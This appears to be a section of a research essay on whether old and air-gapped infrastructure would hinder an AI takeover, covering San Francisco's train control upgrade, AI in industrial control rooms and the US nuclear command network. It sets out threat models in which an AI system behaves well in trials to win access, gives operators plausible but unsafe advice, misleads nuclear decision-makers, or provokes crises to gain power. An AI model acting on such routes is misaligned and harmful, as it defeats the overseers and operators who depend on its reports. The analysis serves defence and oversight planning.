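| Stage | Dates | Cost |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Project development and Phase 0 | January 2021 to May 2026 | $129 million |
| Trial on two street corridors | November 2026 to July 2028 | $155 million |
| Subway | September 2027 to February 2030 | $175 million |
| Remaining street sections | May 2028 to July 2034 | $241 million |

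Construction for the street trial isn't due to start until June 2027, more than six years after the project began. Money is one reason for the long preparation. The trial's $155 million comes from seven funds, and the agencies were still asking the state for $41 million of it in late 2025.

City of San Francisco's *Mayor London Breed Announces $130 Million State Grant* listed the subway work as starting in late 2026 and ending in early 2030. The start is now most of a year later, but the end date hasn't changed, which leaves less time to fix problems. If the agency finishes on time, the old system will have run the subway for about 32 years.

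The Voice of San Francisco reports that Hitachi Rail will receive $212 million to install the new system and another $114 million to support it afterwards. Government Technology's *S.F. Muni OKs $212M Technology to Replace Floppy Disks* reports that the support will last 20 years, so the equipment chosen today may still be controlling trains around 2050, when it too will be old.

A busy railway is hard to rebuild because it has to keep carrying passengers during the work. Power grids and waterworks can't close for a few years either.

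### Whether slow adoption would limit AI

Arvind Narayanan and Sayash Kapoor, computer scientists at Princeton, expect AI to spread slowly wherever mistakes have serious consequences. In *AI as Normal Technology*, published by the Knight First Amendment Institute, they distinguish between inventing an AI method, building products that use it, and people adopting those products. Each step takes time, so even if AI's abilities improve suddenly, organisations may only gradually let it do more. They cite David's history of electrification as a precedent.

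Narayanan and Kapoor's more direct evidence comes from about 50 uses of machine learning to make decisions about individuals, such as predicting crime or child maltreatment. Most relied on decades-old statistical techniques. The two researchers attribute much of this delay to safety, because complex models can fail in ways nobody anticipated during testing. One tool for predicting sepsis seemed accurate in its developer's tests but missed two-thirds of cases in hospitals. Self-driving cars took over two decades to develop because safety limited how fast companies could expand road testing.

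The part of Narayanan and Kapoor's argument that matters most for takeover is their claim that an AI system would have to earn trust by performing reliably in less critical work long before anyone gave it access to consequential decisions. They argue that a system that took its instructions too literally would fail at that stage, and that its owners would shut it down and redesign it. Their analysis does not cover military AI.

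This argument is persuasive for incompetent AI systems. But a competent system that wanted control would have a reason to behave well in every trial, since a good record would get it more access. Agent-5 does this in AI 2027. Narayanan and Kapoor regard such deception as an engineering problem and think developers can detect it by examining the system's internals and by using other AI systems. If they are wrong, slow adoption would delay a takeover without making it less likely to succeed. The delay could still be valuable, because researchers would have more time to learn how to detect deception.

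In *AI As Profoundly Abnormal Technology*, the AI Futures Project, the group behind AI 2027, argues that the most aggressive adopters set the pace and that Narayanan and Kapoor looked only at the most cautious. Hospitals still have no good AI tool for predicting sepsis, but the reply cites a study in which 76% of doctors used ChatGPT for clinical decisions. Most of them didn't need their hospital to buy anything or train them.

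AI has also spread faster than some earlier technologies. In August 2024, within two years of the first mass-market product, 40% of American adults were using generative AI. Personal computers had reached only 20% after three years. Narayanan and Kapoor point out that computers were expensive and that AI accounted for at most 3.5% of working hours. Those figures are now more than two years old, and hours aren't a good measure of influence, because an operator can ask a chatbot which breaker to open and act on the answer within a minute.

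The two sides agree more about industry than about AI in general. The AI Futures Project agrees that industrial uses face more barriers, especially where companies must build robots or refit factories. It expects AI companies, governments and the armed forces to matter most. *AI Is Not Normal Technology*, a reply on the forum LessWrong, rejects the word "normal" but agrees that Narayanan and Kapoor make good points about slow adoption in safety-critical fields.

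Even so, the average pace of adoption can be misleading. If 2% of 1,000 utilities gave an AI system direct control of their pumps, it could disrupt any of those 20, although any particular plant it needed would probably belong to one of the other 980.

Slow adoption of AI does not protect an organisation against a break-in. In the Knight First Amendment Institute's *Do AI Risks Require Extraordinary Government Intervention*, Narayanan and Kapoor acknowledge that an attacker doesn't have to wait for organisations to adopt AI. They list power grids among the under-defended systems. They recommend spending more on finding and fixing weaknesses, because they think restrictions on AI models would keep dangerous capabilities away from attackers for only a few months.

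### Rewriting old software

AI might also speed up the replacement of old systems. In *Rewriting Bun in Rust* (July 2026), Jarred Sumner described translating a software project of about 535,000 lines into another programming language in 11 days, with one engineer supervising Claude. Owners often keep outdated software because rewriting it would cost too much, and that reason is getting weaker.

Writing software is only part of replacing a control system, however. If the stages follow one another, then

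total time = software time ÷ speed-up + time for everything else

If four years of a 13-year project were software work and AI made that work 100 times faster, the project would still take just over nine years. San Francisco would still have to raise the money, install equipment along the tracks and test it with real trains. Testing is also riskier than for ordinary software. A programmer can run a new version thousands of times overnight and throw away the failures, but a waterworks rarely has a second plant to experiment on.

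AI may do more to connect old equipment than to replace it. According to the joint guidance on AI in OT from CISA, ASD's ACSC and their partners, much older equipment lacks standard data formats, which makes it harder to use with AI. A programmer with an AI assistant could write a translator for one old controller fairly cheaply. The owner might then keep the controller for another ten years, with a modern computer sending it commands. A survey of the plant's equipment would show almost nothing new, even though the old controller had become much easier to reach.

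### AI in the control room

Robert M. Lee of Dragos wrote in September 2026 that manufacturers, electricity grids and data centres were moving AI from supporting roles into the control loop, where its output directly affects the equipment. Some companies are exploring AI agents for mines and for battery, solar and wind farms. Lee says boards, executives and investors are pushing for this, which puts pressure on testing time.

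Lee gives no percentages, and figures for office work are a poor substitute. The AI Futures Project's 2025 reply cites a survey in which 51% of government employees used AI daily or several times a week, but most of them presumably did not operate machinery.

Any official figures would probably be too low. *SoK* (Thapa, Baruwal Chhetri and colleagues, 2026), a review of AI in critical infrastructure, warns about "shadow AI", which staff use without approval or records. An engineer might ask a public chatbot to explain a fault or write code for a controller. The review concludes that infrastructure organisations are adopting generative AI and AI agents faster than methods for checking them are maturing.

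Thapa and colleagues also describe a scenario in which an AI system with no direct control causes serious trouble. An electricity transmission company uses an AI assistant that reads its manuals, incident records and notes about the grid. An attacker corrupts one of these sources, and the assistant recommends a switching action that is plausible but unsafe. The operator is tired and short of time, and the advice seems consistent with procedure, so they follow it. An assistant with aims of its own could give the same advice without any attacker. An air gap wouldn't prevent this, because the operator carries the instruction across it.

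The joint guidance, from agencies in seven countries, covers both kinds of AI. The agencies want owners to limit AI's active control of equipment unless a person is involved in the decision. They say large language models "almost certainly should not be used to make safety decisions" in OT. Each process that uses AI should be able to return to ordinary automation or manual control, and owners should decide in advance how badly the AI must perform before that happens. The agencies also prefer that plants push data out to an AI system rather than give it a permanent connection into the plant. Owners should record the AI's actions under an identity clearly distinct from those of people and ordinary machines.

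Owners may acquire AI without looking for it. The agencies say some OT devices now come with built-in AI that may need an internet connection to work, so a utility replacing a broken controller could end up with both AI and an internet connection. The agencies advise owners to negotiate contracts that let them turn such features off, and to ask whether the product can work without constant access to the vendor's cloud.

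Human oversight is the hardest of these demands to meet. Narayanan and Kapoor doubt that it works when a person has to approve every action, because the person either approves actions without scrutiny or slows the system so much that a less safe competitor wins. They prefer automatic limits, regular audits and monitoring that alerts a person only when something looks wrong. The agencies recognise part of the problem, warning that when an AI system is in direct control, trouble can escalate before operators notice.

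An operator's approval is a better safeguard if the operator can check the AI's reports another way. The agencies suggest training staff to do this with voltage readings, vibration sensors or their own senses. That is easier at a plant where staff still work near the equipment. The agencies also warn that staff who rely heavily on AI may lose the manual skills that the fallback requires. A plant could then meet the demand for a manual mode while its staff become less able to use it.

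Gartner (2026), a consultancy, forecasts that misconfigured AI will shut down national critical infrastructure in a G20 country by 2028. In its example, an AI system that balances a power grid mistakes ordinary demand for instability and cuts off whole regions. Wam Voster, a Gartner analyst, thinks the cause of the next major failure could be as small as "a misplaced decimal". Gartner recommends an override that only authorised operators can use, a full digital copy of the plant for testing changes, and a way to quickly reverse changes to the AI.

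This prediction comes from a consultancy that sells advice on the subject, and its announcement includes no probability or method. The prediction is also less bold than it sounds, because it requires only one country to have a shutdown. If each of the G20's 19 member countries, excluding its two regional unions, had an independent 5% chance of such a shutdown by 2028, the chance of at least one would be about 62%. The likelihood also depends heavily on what counts as shutting down national infrastructure, which could mean anything from a short regional blackout to weeks without power.

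Gartner forecasts an accident, but an AI system that could black out a region by mistake could also do it deliberately. Investigators might then blame a bad setting, as the engineers at Petro Rabigh first blamed a faulty controller.

### Easier to reach and easier to watch

Modernisation can make infrastructure more vulnerable to an AI system while also making the system's interference easier to notice. In San Francisco, for example, drivers operate trains by sight on the streets, so there is no automatic control there for an intruder to take over. The new system will extend train control to those streets and use Wi-Fi and cellular signals to track each train precisely. An intruder could then interfere with more of the network, but staff would also find it easier to spot a train in the wrong place.

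SFMTA says that if the new technology fails during the street trial, drivers can easily switch trains to manual mode and run them as they do now. Manual driving will remain a good fallback as long as drivers get enough practice.

Newer equipment can also attract attackers. Lee reports that the hackers responsible for Ukraine's blackouts in 2015 and 2016 attacked Poland's renewable energy systems in December 2025. He describes these systems as the kind of infrastructure that companies are using AI to optimise.

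Whether an upgrade makes an unnoticed action less likely depends on how much it changes an AI system's chance of reaching the plant and its chance of going unnoticed there. Suppose an AI system has a 5% chance of reaching an old plant and a 60% chance of going unnoticed there, so the chance of an unnoticed action is 3%. If an upgrade triples the chance of reaching the plant to 15% and better monitoring halves the chance of going unnoticed to 30%, the overall chance rises to 4.5%. Monitoring would have to bring the chance of going unnoticed below 20% for the upgrade to lower the overall chance.

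Lee sensibly recommends that owners install monitoring before they add AI, which would also give them a record of how the plant normally behaves. Owners may want to install the connections first, because those bring immediate savings and monitoring seems useful only when something goes wrong. But an owner who connects a plant without monitoring it gives up its isolation and gets little in return.

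An outward data diode would avoid much of this trade-off, but it would also prevent an outside AI system from running the plant. An owner paying for that service could put the AI system inside the plant instead. The diode would then keep out other intruders but not the AI system, which would already be inside.

An AI system that the owner has put in charge of the equipment already has access to the plant, so the owner depends entirely on noticing what it does. That may be difficult. Lee expects AI to make the cause of a failure harder to find, because it adds automatic decisions to plants that already record too little. The agencies list detecting unusual equipment behaviour as a possible use of AI, but an owner who had the same system run and monitor the equipment would be relying on it to report itself. A log the system can't edit and a few gauges that staff read themselves would be more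 useful against it than another firewall.

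## Nuclear command systems as a test case

The best-known argument that old technology improves security comes from the American nuclear forces. For decades, the US Air Force sent launch orders over a network that stored data on eight-inch floppy disks, and officials said the network's age helped keep intruders out. If age and isolation can stop an AI system anywhere, they should do so here, because few infrastructure operators have more money or vet their staff more carefully.

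### A launch network with no internet address

The Strategic Automated Command and Control System (SACCS) carries emergency action messages, the formal orders from command centres to bombers and missile crews. In 2016, GAO, which audits federal spending for Congress, reported that the system was 53 years old. At the time, it ran on an IBM Series/1, a computer from the 1970s, and used floppy disks that held 80 kilobytes each.

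SACCS is one of several systems that can send a launch order, so an AI system that disabled it would not stop the order. The U.S. Air Force's *Worldwide Joint Strategic Communications* (2015), a budget document, calls SACCS the "primary non-survivable" system for these messages, which means the Air Force doesn't count on it to survive a nuclear attack.

FedTech (2016) reported that the Defense Department justified keeping the disks by arguing that the old technology isolated the system. A Pentagon spokeswoman told New Hampshire Public Radio (2016) that SACCS remained in use because "it still works".

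The fullest public account is an article by the journalist Valerie Insinna, reprinted in USAF CSDS's *CSDS News and Analysis* (2019). Lieutenant Colonel Jason Rossi, whose squadron maintained SACCS, told her that "it's the age that provides that security". He added that nobody can hack a system that has no IP address, the number that identifies a device on the internet and similar networks.

But Rossi's squadron had replaced the floppy disks with solid-state storage in June 2019, four months before that interview, and he still thought the system was secure. Evidently the system was protected by its lack of an IP address, not by the disks, and a new network could also be built without one.

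SACCS also changed more than its disks suggested. Young Air Force programmers constantly updated its software, mostly the parts that missile crews and other users see. Rossi acknowledged recent improvements to "speed or connectivity" but gave no details. The network's security therefore depended partly on who wrote the new code and how they checked it, as is true of any isolated plant that accepts updates.

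### What the age cost

By 2015, some of the equipment had worn out and nobody could repair it, because manufacturers had stopped making the parts. The Air Force warned in its budget document that this jeopardised its ability to meet the military's standards for nuclear communications, and that SACCS might stop working once the spares ran out. It asked for $5.3 million to start designing a replacement, which it expected to fail less often.

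The skills to maintain the system were also scarce. Its programs were in assembly language, a low-level code that is hard to write and maintain, according to a GAO profile quoted in Task & Purpose's *US nuclear forces have quietly kissed their floppy disks goodbye*. Airmen who had trained on modern equipment had to learn to solder. The Air Force hired civilians for the most delicate repairs, such as replacing a copper wire in a circuit board under a microscope, because airmen would have needed years of training. Some repair staff could diagnose a faulty part from its fault code alone.

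That expertise protects the system because an outsider would struggle to acquire it, and because the people who have it are the most likely to notice that a fault looks odd. Both protections would weaken if a few experienced technicians retired.

The new storage was due by the end of September 2017 but arrived 21 months late. GAO listed a full replacement for the 2020 fiscal year, but when Insinna asked about it in October 2019, an Air Force colonel would confirm only that the service was looking for one.

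Unreliability matters more in a launch network than in most old equipment. Nuclear forces must always be ready to act on a real order and must never act without one. Isolation helps prevent action without an order, but equipment that might break down makes it less certain that forces can act on a real one. Even without an intruder, worn-out parts could make leaders doubt that an order to retaliate would get through. Leaders with that doubt may feel pressure to act before they are sure that an attack is real.

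### RAND's nuclear scenario

RAND's study of extinction considered three ways that AI might lead to nuclear war, according to The Sociable, which quotes it. A government could deliberately put AI into its decision-making. AI could deceive decision-makers with persuasive messages about an adversary or manipulated technical data. Or, if safeguards weakened in future, AI could take control without permission. The team found "no plausible way for AI to overcome existing constraints to cause extinction". This finding about extinction does not show that launch systems are out of AI's reach.

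The constraints Vermeer describes in Scientific American are mostly physical. Even if an AI system somehow gained the ability to launch all of the more than 12,000 warheads in nine countries, he expects that some people would survive, because humanity is too numerous and spread out. The fires would produce less ash than the impact that wiped out the dinosaurs, and there aren't enough warheads to irradiate all the usable farmland.

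This argument assumes the AI system has complete control of the weapons, so it doesn't support the claim that legacy and air-gapped infrastructure would act as a brake on a takeover. The argument would be just as strong if every launch network were on the public internet. It also offers little reassurance about a war that kills billions of people but leaves survivors.

An AI system seeking power would have a reason to avoid a war on that scale, since it would lose power stations and chip factories that it needed. A smaller crisis, such as one that set two governments against each other, might be more useful to it. The system might also want to stop a launch. The Federation of American Scientists' *Artificial Intelligence, and Nuclear Command, Control, and Communications* (2025) reports a suggestion made at a 2025 workshop that an AI agent could take over a nuclear system and prevent a launch.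 The duplicate message systems would make that difficult.

### Misleading the people who decide

Deception does not require access to the launch network. RAND's *Will Artificial Intelligence Undermine Nuclear Stability?* (2018) warned that AI could make nuclear war more likely without directly controlling a weapon. Three more recent publications explain in more detail how this might happen.

Shaw, Williams and colleagues (2025) interviewed 32 experts for *Nuclear Security Implications of AI and Emerging Technologies*, a Nuclear Threat Initiative report. In the United States, only the president can order the use of nuclear weapons. False information could lead a president to retaliate against an attack that never happened, dismiss reports of a real one, or doubt that the armed forces were ready or loyal. Several interviewees worried about "good decisions based on bad information". The report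 concludes that keeping a person in charge may be necessary but not sufficient.

The staff are exposed too. The father of one of the report's authors worked as a military meteorologist in Montana in 1969. He usually had less than $10 in his wallet and ordered from a catalogue at most once a year, so foreign spies could learn very little about him. Data brokers now sell information about his successors, who carry smartphones that have IP addresses even if their launch network does not.

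Shaw and colleagues were writing about hostile states that use AI, but their argument also applies to AI systems acting for themselves, and in one respect more strongly. A foreign state has to find a way to get false information to the president, while an AI system that helps write the briefings, as Agent-5 does in AI 2027, already has that access. One interviewee pointed out that briefing papers from a language model can look so polished that a president assumes experienced staff have considered every line carefully.

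The Federation of American Scientists' *Artificial Intelligence and Nuclear Risks* (2026) reports on a meeting of more than 60 specialists. In it, Austin Long of MIT asks what would change if the president's reference material, now a paper binder known as the Black Book, became digital. A tablet could first show the same pages, then link to databases, suggest information the president hadn't asked for, and eventually recommend a course of action. Long thinks each step might be reasonable but probably adds risk.

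Software can't alter a page in a binder, but Long notes that machine learning already does much of the first sorting of the satellite images that American planners use to choose targets. An uncaught sorting error could therefore reach the president in print. Long says this use of machine learning hasn't produced risky results so far and may prevent errors like the accidental bombing of the Chinese embassy in Belgrade in 1999.

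Shanahan (2025), a retired US Air Force general, makes a similar point in *Artificial Intelligence and Nuclear Command and Control* about the systems surrounding nuclear command. He expects AI to spread through ordinary intelligence and surveillance, where it will influence nuclear decisions indirectly. The people making those decisions may not know it is there. He wants staff to disclose any use of generative AI in assessments that support nuclear options.

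The main defence against false information is to have several independent sources. American missile warning uses both infrared and radar data. Suppose, with invented numbers, that each source gives a false alarm on one day in 1,000. If they are independent, both will give one on the same day about once in 2,700 years. But if one program processes both sets of data, and its errors cause a tenth of each source's false alarms by affecting both at once, they will be wrong together about once in 27 years. An AI system that controlled that program could cause both false alarms deliberately.

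Shaw and colleagues suggest having several distinct AI models vote on whether a warning is real. This would help only if the models made different mistakes, and models trained on the same data might not.

None of these reports documents a case in which AI misled a nuclear commander. They collect expert opinion, and much of the relevant detail is secret. They make a good case that isolation leaves this route open, but they can't establish how likely an AI system would be to succeed. It would have to fool people trained to expect deception, and probably more than one source of information at once.

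### What modernisation changes

Old equipment in the nuclear command system has so far unintentionally hindered official uses of AI. Participants in the Federation of American Scientists' 2025 workshop concluded that much of the American system is too old to run AI in operations. They saw this as a chance to decide where AI should be off limits before anyone could install it. The chance won't last, because the United States expects to spend nearly $1 trillion over the next decade on operating, maintaining and modernising its nuclear forces.

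Whether nuclear command systems already contain AI depends on how AI is defined. Shanahan wrote in September 2025 that there was no evidence that any nuclear state intended to build AI directly into these systems. The Federation of American Scientists says that some parts already contain AI, but its examples include older, rule-based software that combines warning data from several command centres.

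Modernisation will bring more software and more connections. Shaw and colleagues recommend replacing a few large military satellites with big constellations like SpaceX's Starlink, which are harder to destroy. Some proposals would also use commercial systems for nuclear communications. Either change would make the network more likely to survive an attack, but the network's security would then depend on more companies and more code.

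AI should also make faults easier to diagnose. It could monitor equipment and predict when a part will fail, which the specialists at the Federation of American Scientists' 2026 meeting considered one of its safer uses. For a network like SACCS, this would preserve some of what the repair staff now know from experience. The meeting's organisers want firm barriers to prevent such tools from gradually being used in decision-making.

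The effect of speed is harder to judge. General Anthony Cotton, then head of US Strategic Command, told a Senate subcommittee in March 2025 that the command would use AI to "enable and accelerate decision-making". Faster analysis could give a president more time to think, but it could also encourage everyone to decide sooner. One panellist at the 2026 meeting argued that delay has often been useful because it leaves room for diplomacy.

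A new launch network could keep the protection Rossi valued. Modern parts, better logs and automatic fault-finding don't require a connection to outside networks, so the Air Force could upgrade without adding one.

### Promises of human control

Governments have mostly responded by promising to keep people in charge. The table sets out the main American and Chinese statements that Shanahan describes.

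| Date | Who | Commitment | Form |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| 2022 | United States, Britain and France | Human control of actions critical to "informing and executing" nuclear decisions | Written paper for the United Nations, with no mention of AI |
| November 2024 | Presidents Biden and Xi | AI must not replace human judgment in launching nuclear weapons | Nonbinding, in the White House's published account of their meeting |
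| March 2025 | General Cotton, for US Strategic Command | AI will remain subordinate to human authority and accountability | Testimony to a Senate subcommittee |

Cotton made his promise in the same testimony in which he said AI would speed up decisions. AI could remain subordinate in his sense and still give commanders a false picture of events.

The 2022 paper, the oldest of these statements, has the most useful wording because its promise about "informing" decisions covers warnings and advice, whereas the 2024 agreement covers only the launch itself. An American draft declaration on military AI contained the same language, but the final version doesn't mention nuclear weapons.

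Four of the five major nuclear states, presumably all but Russia, have now made some statement of this kind. The Federation's 2025 workshop found no agreement on what human control means in practice. Long calls such promises the "lowest-hanging fruit" and expects verification to be much harder. Inspectors can count missiles, but they would have trouble determining how much of a president's briefing came from AI.

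Governments also have selfish reasons not to let AI decide whether to launch nuclear weapons. AI Frontiers' *AI Will Not Start a Nuclear War, but Humans Might* points out that there is no data from past nuclear wars to train AI on, and that an enemy might manipulate its inputs. These are equally good reasons to distrust AI's advice about whether to launch, though governments seem more willing to accept such advice.

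The Soviet Union built a semi-automated system called Perimetr. Once someone had activated it and certain conditions were met, it would enable a launch without further action by the leadership. Long explains that Soviet leaders wanted to guarantee retaliation but had no clear line of succession and didn't trust their officers enough to delegate the decision. Perimetr was Cold War technology, yet it needed less human judgment than the American system does now, so a system's age is a poor guide to how much it relies on people.

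### How far the nuclear case supports the brake claim

SACCS is good evidence that isolation can keep a remote intruder away from a command network, though the public record can't rule out intrusions that stayed secret. It is weaker evidence for old equipment in general, because the Air Force paid specialists to repair circuit boards by hand and kept other ways to send the same message. A small-town waterworks with a controller of the same age may have neither, which would leave its owner with unreliable equipment and little of the protection SACCS had.

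Even good isolation protects only against commands that bypass people. Suppose, again with invented numbers, that an AI system has a 1% chance of sending a harmful command to a plant directly and a 0.5% chance of persuading an operator to send one. Isolation that makes the direct route 100 times less likely to work cuts the total risk from about 1.5% to about 0.5%. Further isolation would barely reduce the risk, and the owner would do better to give the operator an independent way to check what the AI system says.

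Most operators can check the information they receive more easily than a president can. After a missile warning, leaders may have only minutes to decide, and they can't go and look. A waterworks operator who gets strange advice about a pump can usually phone a colleague or walk over and read the gauge.
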